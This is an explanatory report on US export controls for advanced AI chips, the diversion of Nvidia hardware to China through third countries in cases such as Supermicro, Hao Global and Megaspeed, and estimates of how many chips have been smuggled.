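# AI chip smuggling and the working life of chips beyond government control

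## Which chips are controlled, and what makes computing power ungoverned

AI chips are the processors that data centers use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to send the most powerful ones to China, and until January 2026 its policy was to deny applications by default. Large numbers have still reached China, some smuggled and some sold lawfully. Once installed, a chip can run for years in a building that US officials cannot enter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency responsible for writing and enforcing export controls, writes its rules mainly for chips that are about to change hands or cross a border, and it has much less control over chips already running.

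### The chip, the server and the companies that sell them

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors first built for video games that suit AI because they perform many multiplications at once. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, designs the H100 and the closely related H200, both from its "Hopper" generation, as well as the newer Blackwell chips. Its rival AMD sells the MI325X. Customers usually buy these chips in servers, rack-mounted computers that typically hold eight AI chips along with ordinary processors, memory and networking. A large data center links thousands of these servers.

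Several companies handle a chip before anyone uses it. Nvidia designs the H200, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer, makes it in Taiwan. Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell build the chips into machines, and distributors resell many of them. A data-center operator then installs the machines and may rent out their computing power, in which case the customer who trains a model never touches the hardware. A chip designer may know its direct customers well but know very little about who buys from them.

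The same H100 can serve a hospital, a shopping site or a weapons laboratory, because all three use it to multiply large tables of numbers, and nothing in the hardware marks a job as military. When the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed the 2022 controls, it cited China's strategy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian technology also serves the armed forces. Its latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists the uses of advanced models that the bureau fears: weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A ban on military sales alone would be hard to police, since a civilian buyer can lend or resell its machines. This is a large part of the case for controlling chips by how powerful they are, regardless of the declared user.

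### How US law follows a chip abroad

US rules distinguish three kinds of movement. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 734.13 Export*, an export includes any shipment out of the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, a reexport includes a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a foreign country. If a company in California ships a server to Malaysia, the Malaysian buyer sells it to another buyer in Malaysia, and the second buyer sends it to Shenzhen, the server has gone through an export, an in-country transfer and a reexport. BIS can require a license for each.

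Many AI chips never enter the United States, since a Taiwanese factory can ship directly to an Asian customer. US law applies to them through the foreign direct product rules, which place a foreign-made item under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant that is itself such a product. Advanced chip factories depend heavily on American design software and manufacturing equipment, so the rules cover the AI chips discussed here.

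The controls also apply to companies. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, the existing restriction covers chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country on BIS's Country Group D:5 list. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a license just as its parent does.

All of this is legal reach. BIS can make a resale in Malaysia unlawful, but somebody still has to notice the resale.

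### Total processing performance

To decide which chips to control, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions) × (length in bits of the numbers involved)

The formula includes a factor of two because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. Nvidia's published speed for the H100, about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, already includes this doubling. Multiplying it by 8 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The result is the same for 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes half as fast. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s. That works out to 16,000 each, which is consistent with the figure above. A server's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs,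 so eight H100s come to around 127,000.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, counts chips in H100-equivalents (H100e) based on their 8-bit speed. For most purposes, a chip's H100e is its TPP divided by the H100's TPP.

TPP measures a chip's arithmetic performance but not how fast it can fetch data from memory, which often limits how quickly a trained model can answer users. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H100's, but its memory is faster. This makes the H20 considerably more useful for running models than its TPP suggests.

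### The rules from October 2022 to January 2026

Earlier US controls covered chipmaking equipment and particular companies, such as the telecommunications firm Huawei. In October 2022, BIS began controlling whole classes of advanced chips and the computers that contain them. A chip fell under the main control if it was powerful and could exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections that it could sell to China without a license.

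The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route in October 2023. BIS dropped the test of connection speed and relied on TPP. For smaller chips, it also considered TPP per square millimeter of silicon, so that buyers could not get the same computing power by combining many of them. Any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the H800, now needed a license for China. The H20, which came later, was well below that threshold.

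In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for some buyers and destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also applied it to the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of certain advanced closed models. Exporters were not due to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, which it never enforced. A Malaysian or Singaporean company with no Chinese parent could therefore keep buying advanced chips without a license until BIS changed the rules for those countries in November 2026.

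In April 2025, the US Commerce Department imposed a separate license requirement on the H20. Epoch AI estimates that China had by then imported almost $18 billion worth of the chips, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. The US government lifted the restriction in July, and the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports.

The largest loosening came in January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau, provided the chips have a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and the MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips are too powerful. The memory limit partly makes up for TPP not measuring memory bandwidth.

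An applicant has to certify, among other things, that:

- the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will stay at or below half of what the company has shipped to US customers for use at home;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment, by sample if it chooses;
- the Chinese recipient will screen its customers and keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely.

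The applicant must also name the remote users in China and several other countries. BIS kept the presumption of denial for reexports and in-country transfers, so a Chinese buyer needs permission to resell a licensed H200 to another firm in China and will probably not get it.

### Three kinds of ungoverned compute

Ungoverned compute means working AI chips whose location, owner and use no responsible authority can verify or restrict. Here, the responsible authority is the one that administers the export controls. The Chinese government can inspect a data center in Shenzhen, but it has no duty to enforce American rules, and Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China.

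**Diverted chips** are those that went to a user or country other than the one declared. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had entered China this way by the end of 2025, though the true number could be much lower or higher. Their paperwork is deliberately false, and whoever holds them has strong reasons to stay hidden. Governments can respond with ordinary law enforcement, by tracing shipments, prosecuting intermediaries and cutting off suppliers. These measures work best before a chip arrives, because convicting a broker does not bring back servers already delivered to his customers.

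**Chips lawfully sold abroad without any built-in means of checking them** are a different problem, because no one need have broken the law. A data center in Southeast Asia may hold thousands of H100s and keep honest records, but officials have only those records to rely on. According to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, a governable chip would need a secure module that can prove what firmware the chip is running and block the chip from working without a current license. A register of owners and, where necessary, physical inspections would back this up. Few chips now in service have anything close. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, report that Nvidia has software that can tell which country a chip is in, but that it appears to work only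 on Blackwell-class chips and cannot disable them.

The owners of these lawfully sold chips are at least identifiable, and many want to keep buying from Nvidia. Inspections, reporting duties and offers to replace old hardware have some chance of working with these owners, but would have none with smugglers.

**Chips lawfully licensed to China** come with a named buyer and written conditions, but Tang and Tran doubt that they are as well governed as this suggests. A buyer can redirect chips after import, a shell company can conceal who benefits, and military-civil fusion blurs the line between commercial and military customers. US officials have little leverage in China to find out whether any of this has happened. The H20s that Nvidia sold before April 2025 are even less governed, because they needed no license and so carry no license conditions. Washington controls chips in China mostly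 by deciding how many to approve for sale, of what kind, and to whom. After the sale, reliable checks would require Chinese cooperation or a mechanism in the chip that its owner could not defeat.

It is unclear how many H200s are in use in China as a result of this policy. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that chips had been delivered under Chinese import licenses, but that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and said in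 November that it had stopped shipping them.

Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, adds that several Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. That count is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion, which would be only $4,000 per chip when spread over 600,000 chips. Even the older H100 was valued at around $25,000 in the smuggling cases that Epoch AI collected. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales or the Hong Kong count is too high. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. If the count is right, the chips are therefore already past the point where the US requires an export license, and only Beijing's import policy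 keeps them idle.

A chip can also change category. A licensed H200 becomes a diverted chip if its buyer secretly passes it to a military institute. So do the chips in a legitimately purchased server in Malaysia if someone trucks it to the port under a false description. Without a way to check, officials may not learn of the change for months, if at all.

### Flow and stock

Annual shipments are a flow. The installed stock is everything in working order at a given moment, whenever it arrived. A simple equation connects them:

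next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − attrition rate) + new arrivals

The attrition rate is the share of chips that fail or go out of service in a year. In a hypothetical case, 100,000 chips are in place, 40,000 more arrive each year and attrition is 10 percent. If enforcement cut arrivals in half, which would be a remarkable success, the stock would still grow to 110,000 in the first year. If enforcement stopped arrivals completely, 90,000 chips would remain after one year and about 59,000 after five. With a lower attrition rate, the stock would decline more slowly.

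Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is a cumulative flow. It adds up what arrived through 2025 without subtracting chips that have since failed, so the working stock from those shipments must be somewhat smaller. Comparing a cumulative total like this with one year's legal imports would make smuggling look far bigger than it is.

Export controls mainly govern the movement of chips, not chips already installed, because a license requirement is triggered by an event such as a shipment, a sale or a change of user. For a long time BIS did not count renting out computing power as such an event. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computational capacity fell outside the export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. The November 2026 rule changes this for large foreign data centers. National Law Review's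 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed there can need a new authorization if their use changes. The rule therefore reaches some installed chips, those whose operators are known and want to keep doing business with American suppliers. A smuggled server that stays in place, doing the same work for the same owner, involves no new transaction that would require a license.

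## How chips are diverted through third countries

Diversion usually starts with an ordinary purchase. A company in the United States or Southeast Asia orders servers, tells the seller that it or a local customer will use them, and then passes them on to a buyer in China. Most of the public detail comes from criminal cases. Some defendants have pleaded guilty and others deny the charges, so some of this detail is still only alleged.

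### From order to resale

A smuggling network first needs a company that can pass as a real customer. Hao Global, a Texas company whose owner later pleaded guilty to smuggling, had existed since 2014 but sat idle until October 2024, when it began buying Nvidia chips while operating from a vacant office suite with a fake address, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. In a Florida case, prosecutors allege that a firm named Janford Realtor acted as the buyer of chips bound for China. The firm had never completed a real-estate deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

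A seller's screening of new customers should catch buyers like these, but it often relies on documents that the customer supplies. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) quotes messages from a third case in which one defendant praised another company's convincing website and financial records. His partner allegedly replied that he had faked such things weeks earlier.

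The buyer then declares who will use the chips. According to court documents reported by The Wire China, Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of Hao Global, told the computer maker Lenovo that his first batch was for a user in the United States, when the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. For a later order he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. Lenovo described the business as a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork. A domestic sale needs no export license, so no official reviews it, and the only people who can question the declaration work for a company that profits from the sale. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, told The Wire China that even if Nvidia's own checks were perfect, it would still depend on the server builder's checks.

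Next, the chips go to a third country where they need no license. Until November 2026, exports to most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand needed none. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which shipments left the United States labeled for Malaysia or Singapore. The paperwork appeared valid because neither destination required a license at the time, but it was false about where the chips would go afterwards.

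Workers may repack or relabel the hardware in transit. Prosecutors in Houston allege that warehouse workers covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for "SANDKYAN", a company that does not exist, and that the network then declared the goods as "adapters" and exported them to Canada. Customs officers can miss a false description because they cannot open every box, and an officer who did open one would have to identify a circuit board they may never have seen before, labeled with a brand they don't know.

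The onward shipment to China is a reexport and needs a US license, but it happens where US officials are least present. Customs officers in the third country enforce their own country's law, which may not forbid the shipment. The main American check at this stage is a post-shipment verification, in which a Commerce Department officer visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are where they should be. By then the goods may be gone, and a buyer who expects the visit can prepare for it.

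Brokers in China handle the last sale. Some have customers lined up before the order is placed, and others supply resellers. According to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a brief from C4ADS, a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, Chinese universities often buy through regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products. American officials have no check on these sales. Nvidia has some leverage because, as it told The Wire China, it does not support or repair restricted products. A buyer can presumably accept that if the price is low enough or somebody else can do the repairs.

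Payments move in the opposite direction from the chips, which gives banks a chance to notice the diversion. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas (*U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*). The payments passed through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan. But any one bank would have seen little more than a trading company paying for computer equipment, and Lenovo would have seen a Texas customer paying its bill.

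Each of these checks has some use, but it covers only one link in the chain and relies on information from the people being checked.

### The Supermicro case

The Supermicro case is by far the largest US chip-smuggling prosecution by value, and the one in which the most checks took place. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and ran business development as a senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was general manager of its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors originally charged them with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

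The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order servers as though for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The servers contained Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 chips, and nobody had a license to send them to China.

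According to this account, two of the seller's own senior people helped set up the customer, so they knew which documents the compliance staff would want to see.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That was roughly one in every 20 dollars that Supermicro earned in those years, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). The $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 purchased, though news reports often give it as the value of the smuggled goods. The U.S. Department of Justice gives a figure for actual diversion only for a few weeks, from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers allegedly went to China. Prosecutors plainly think the full amount was larger, since they describe Company-1 as a pass-through that staged thousands of fake servers, and they may have to show at trial how much larger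 it was.

Supermicro's compliance team noticed something odd, and as the orders grew, it put holds on shipments and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Liaw and Chang then allegedly took steps to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also allege that Chang worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could visit, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

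In August 2025 the compliance team physically counted 2,107 servers at Company-1's storage sites. At eight chips each, that would be almost 17,000 AI chips. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors were looking at non-working replicas of Supermicro servers, and that the real ones had already gone to China. EconoTimes, citing the indictment, reports that one of the auditors was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

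The Commerce Department did its own inspection in December. Prosecutors say that Sun and others reused some of the same dummies. On 18 December, the day before the inspection, a surveillance camera allegedly recorded them loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the dummies and their boxes. Sun then allegedly answered the officer's questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

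Both inspections seem to have checked only whether the right number of boxes, with the right labels, were in the right building. Switching on a few machines chosen at random would have exposed the dummies, which did not work. Thousands of servers sitting in a warehouse should have been a more basic warning, whatever their serial numbers, because AI servers lose value quickly and a company that spends billions of dollars on them would normally want them running.

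Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, the three original conspiracies and a further conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask for them. He is under home detention in New York, and the court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

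Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large, and prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan. Sun's plea makes the general account of the dummy servers much harder to dispute, but the government still has to prove what Liaw knew or ordered, perhaps with Sun as a witness.

Supermicro presents itself as a victim. Its chief executive wrote in a letter to stakeholders that the schemes had deceived both federal authorities and the company's own compliance team (Supermicro, 2026). The company cut ties with all three men. Fortune (2026) reported in August that a review led by the company's independent directors had found no evidence that management knew of the alleged smuggling or that the company sold controlled products to banned companies or individuals. The first finding depends on who counts as management, since one of the accused was a senior vice president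 with a seat on the board. The second could be true even if every charge in the indictment were also true, because a front company is useful to smugglers when it is not on any banned list.

### How other schemes succeeded or failed

The remaining cases are smaller, and they are informative mainly because different checks worked in them.

Hao Global's network, which was part of a federal investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, adapted after a failure. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu bought or tried to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips for about $160 million. The first deal, worth $10.8 million, was for 60 baseboards, which are circuit boards that hold up to eight GPUs each. A single courier took them from North Carolina to New York with little difficulty, then flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

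The second order was for 300 baseboards with 2,400 chips, at a price of $55.6 million. Commerce Department agents detained the first 32 boards in Atlanta in February 2025. The network switched to warehouses around New York and did the relabeling there. Three months later, someone told investigators about pallets of GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent watched the workers there, and the next day agents took away more than $30 million worth of equipment.

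The smugglers apparently believed that thieves had stolen their chips. According to The Wire China's account of the court papers, a person linked to the Hong Kong buyer offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom. A team checked the goods in view of government cameras, and an associate wired the money to a government-controlled account. When the network then sent three trucks to collect the chips, agents were waiting.

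Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips had reached China by then, according to Covering Katy News. The two other defendants are Fanyue Gong, who allegedly ran the relabeling, and Benlin Yuan, who allegedly organized the inspection team. Both had pleaded not guilty and faced a jury trial in Houston when The Wire China wrote about the case in early 2026. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part.

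The Atlanta detention seems to have caught only one shipment. It was the informant's tip that ended the scheme, or at least this branch of it. Grunewald said the informant had acted "out of the goodness of their heart", which an enforcement system can't count on. The court papers also mention pallets at the New Jersey warehouse from another vendor, in Massachusetts, so Hsu was probably not the network's only source.

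Janford Realtor allegedly played the same part in Tampa as Hao Global did in Texas. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced conspiracy charges against two American citizens and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States. Prosecutors allege that the scheme sent 400 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other involving 50 H200s. The government is seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes still described Janford's role as an allegation. It compares five US cases with 14 defendants in all, and reports guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded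 key evidence.

The messages about faked paperwork come from a case in which the seller's screening appears to have worked. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English tried to buy controlled chips from a California hardware company for shipment to China through Thailand. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with chips that needed a license for export to China. Gerut reports that one company's compliance controls stopped the deal, and a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. Authorities charged all three with conspiracy in March 2026, and as of May the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

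Diligent sellers can stop some smuggling, but a refused buyer can try another seller, which may not know about the refusal. This seller also succeeded partly because, as far as is known, none of its own staff were helping the buyer. Supermicro's compliance team was just as suspicious at first, but two senior colleagues allegedly worked against it.

Two Asian governments have also brought cases. On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 servers built with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell-generation chip. None of the nine has been convicted. Prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers, or nearly 600 chips at eight per server, entered China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, authorities stopped the other 56, but a site inspection had not prevented the earlier shipments. The number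 is small compared with Supermicro's, but the hardware is newer and more powerful than the H200s that Washington now licenses for China, so a legal market in H200s does not remove the reason for smuggling it.

In Singapore, prosecutors have charged four people and four companies over servers that may have contained controlled Nvidia chips. The latest charges are fraud and money laundering (Hsiao, 2026, *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*). Fraud is a sensible charge for a third country to use because lying to a supplier about where goods are going can be a crime under local law, whether or not that country has an export control covering the chips.

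### When the importer runs its own data centers

A cloud company is a better cover for diversion than a shell company because it has a use for thousands of servers. It can import chips for data centers that really exist and show visitors around them, while outsiders still cannot tell where every chip went. Customer screening does little to catch this because the customer is a real business. Continuing to count the chips after delivery would help, but export rules have generally not required it.

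US officials suspect that chips may have been diverted through Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to C4ADS (2026), Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and press reports call it the largest importer of that hardware in Southeast Asia. Published counts put its imports at about 136,000 GPUs and the number catalogued at about 86,000. The dollar value and GPU count of its imports are consistent, since they imply about $34,000 per GPU, a plausible price for chips bought inside servers.

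That leaves about 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for. Some could be in storage, in transit or in buildings that nobody has counted, so the gap does not prove that Megaspeed smuggled 50,000 GPUs. But it is about seven times the number of chips that Hao Global tried to buy, and outsiders cannot account for these GPUs without the company's cooperation or chips that can report their location.

It is also unclear who ultimately owns Megaspeed. C4ADS describes a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were Chinese, the company would have needed a license for the chips wherever it kept them.

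The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after spotting suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the following month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, which the two departments announced on 17 November 2026.

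BIS then added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, its list of organizations to which controlled exports need a license. The rule took effect on 23 November and covers everything subject to US export rules. BIS will presume that it should deny any application. It cited a "significant risk" that the companies were, or would become, involved in diversion. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that BIS did not claim that a diversion had occurred. A committee of officials from several departments makes these listings, and it does not need the proof that a criminal court would.

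Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to the Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*, the company maintains that its business is legal and has brought in lawyers from outside to investigate.

The scope of the listing is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that it leaves out the footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing US technology. That would be a serious gap for chips made in Taiwan. A BIS spokesperson rejected his reading, saying that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Another official said that existing rules already cover AI chips shipped abroad.

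Even on BIS's reading, the listing may have only a modest practical effect. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed about 17 months earlier, so the listing mainly restricts sales by resellers and other suppliers. It does not recover the chips Megaspeed has already received, whether or not the company still has them.

### Diversion in trade and procurement records

Criminal cases cover only the schemes that investigators found. In September 2026, C4ADS instead searched for traces of diversion in routine government and company records. It combined trade data from Southeast Asia, Chinese government procurement documents and corporate ownership records, and counted only chips named explicitly in the documents.

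Trade data from 2023 to 2025 include 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 per shipment, or roughly the price of one server. In November 2026, the United States introduced new license requirements for five countries, but Vietnam and India are not among them. If these shipments are representative, the new rule does not cover part of this trade.

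C4ADS found in the procurement documents, which cover July 2025 to mid-January 2026, that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan, about $1.7 million. The buyers were in cities across China, including Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing. The chips were often listed in a few lines of a large order for many products from many vendors, which makes them hard to spot.

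These purchases can look ordinary. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute under the industry ministry, bought four A100s for a communications management platform. C4ADS traced the supplier to Tsinghua Unigroup, a technology conglomerate with links to the state, and found that it was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University issued a tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards for the remote control of a container terminal, but had not yet awarded the contract.

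These examples are weaker evidence of smuggling than the trade data. A contract shows that somebody in China sold a chip, but it does not show when the chip entered the country. Nvidia could sell A100s to China until October 2022 and A800s for another year. A reseller offering either in 2025 might have smuggled them or might have been selling old or second-hand stock. Contracts for H100s would be stronger evidence, because Nvidia could not sell those chips there without a license.

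The trade data probably has the opposite problem and misses most smuggled shipments. C4ADS could find a shipment only if somebody had described it accurately enough to identify the chip, so its results overrepresent smugglers who didn't lie on the customs form. A search for Nvidia GPUs would miss both Hao Global's first shipment, which went out as "Computer Servers", and the boards relabeled in New York, which allegedly went out as "adapters".

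C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, and comparison with the criminal cases supports this. All 50 shipments together were worth less than 3 percent of what Company-1 allegedly diverted in a few weeks of 2025. The study is good evidence that several routes exist and that small deals are common, but it can't be used to estimate a national total.

Small deals can still matter, depending on the buyer. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes the size of Hao Global's were unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 chips or more that the most advanced models require. He thought the chips might instead go to research institutions or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters. An Nvidia spokesperson disputed the military use, saying that China has more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications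 and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. The university contracts don't establish whether the chips have military uses. C4ADS reports that most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defense industry, but their stated purposes were mostly civilian, and chips bought for a hospital platform can also run weapons simulations.

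## How many chips have been diverted

Nobody has counted the AI chips smuggled into China, and nobody is well placed to do so. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Chinese law and a US-China agreement also reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. Chip companies could find out more, but the law gives them little reason to, since an exporter faces criminal penalties only for willful violations. Every published total is therefore an estimate based on whatever evidence has come to light.

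The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's, from April 2026. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, once from chips that left the legal supply chain outside China and once from chips for sale inside China. A smuggled chip normally passes through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

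### The alleged cases

Epoch AI collected public allegations of chip smuggling from 2024 and 2025, mostly from indictments and investigative journalism, and left out attempts it knew had failed. The allegations add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The H100e figure is higher because many of the chips were B200s, each counted as roughly two and a half H100s.

Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the total: Supermicro, with 141,000 H100e, and Megaspeed, with 111,000. The others range from six chips attributed to a college student to about 10,000 linked to Aperia, a Singapore cloud company. Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

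Both of the big figures count chips that may have been diverted, not chips that anyone saw in China. The Supermicro figure covers everything that Company-1 bought, although prosecutors have quantified only a few weeks of the alleged diversion. The Megaspeed figure represents the roughly 50,000 GPUs that Nvidia could not find when it audited the company. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, without saying how many it found there. But Nvidia had told US officials that it had checked eight data-center operators, and two of them denied having any Megaspeed servers. If all the missing GPUs were found, the alleged total would fall to about 171,000 H100e.

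Epoch AI had already allowed for much of this doubt. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips. It then applied a general discount to every case, assuming that about 80 percent of the reports' allegations were accurate.

### How much depends on the detection rate

Epoch AI estimates total smuggling by dividing known smuggling by the share that investigators and journalists have detected. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent for this share, with a median of 25 percent, but a note gives 10 to 60 percent, with a median of 24.5 percent. The central estimate of total smuggling is nearly the same either way, but its low end is lower if the share could be as high as 80 percent.

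| Share detected | 282,000 H100e divided by that share | With doubtful cases discounted first |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 260,000 |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |

The right-hand column is a rough reconstruction, not Epoch AI's own calculation. It uses the middle of each range above, counting three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the smaller cases, then subtracts 20 percent for inaccurate reports. Dividing the remaining total, about 153,000 H100e, by a detection rate of 25 percent gives 610,000, fairly close to Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for this side of the estimate. The ends of Epoch AI's 90 percent interval, 180,000 and 1.6 million, are also close to the lowest and highest values in the column. The discounts therefore cut the result to about half of what simple division gives,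 and most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate.

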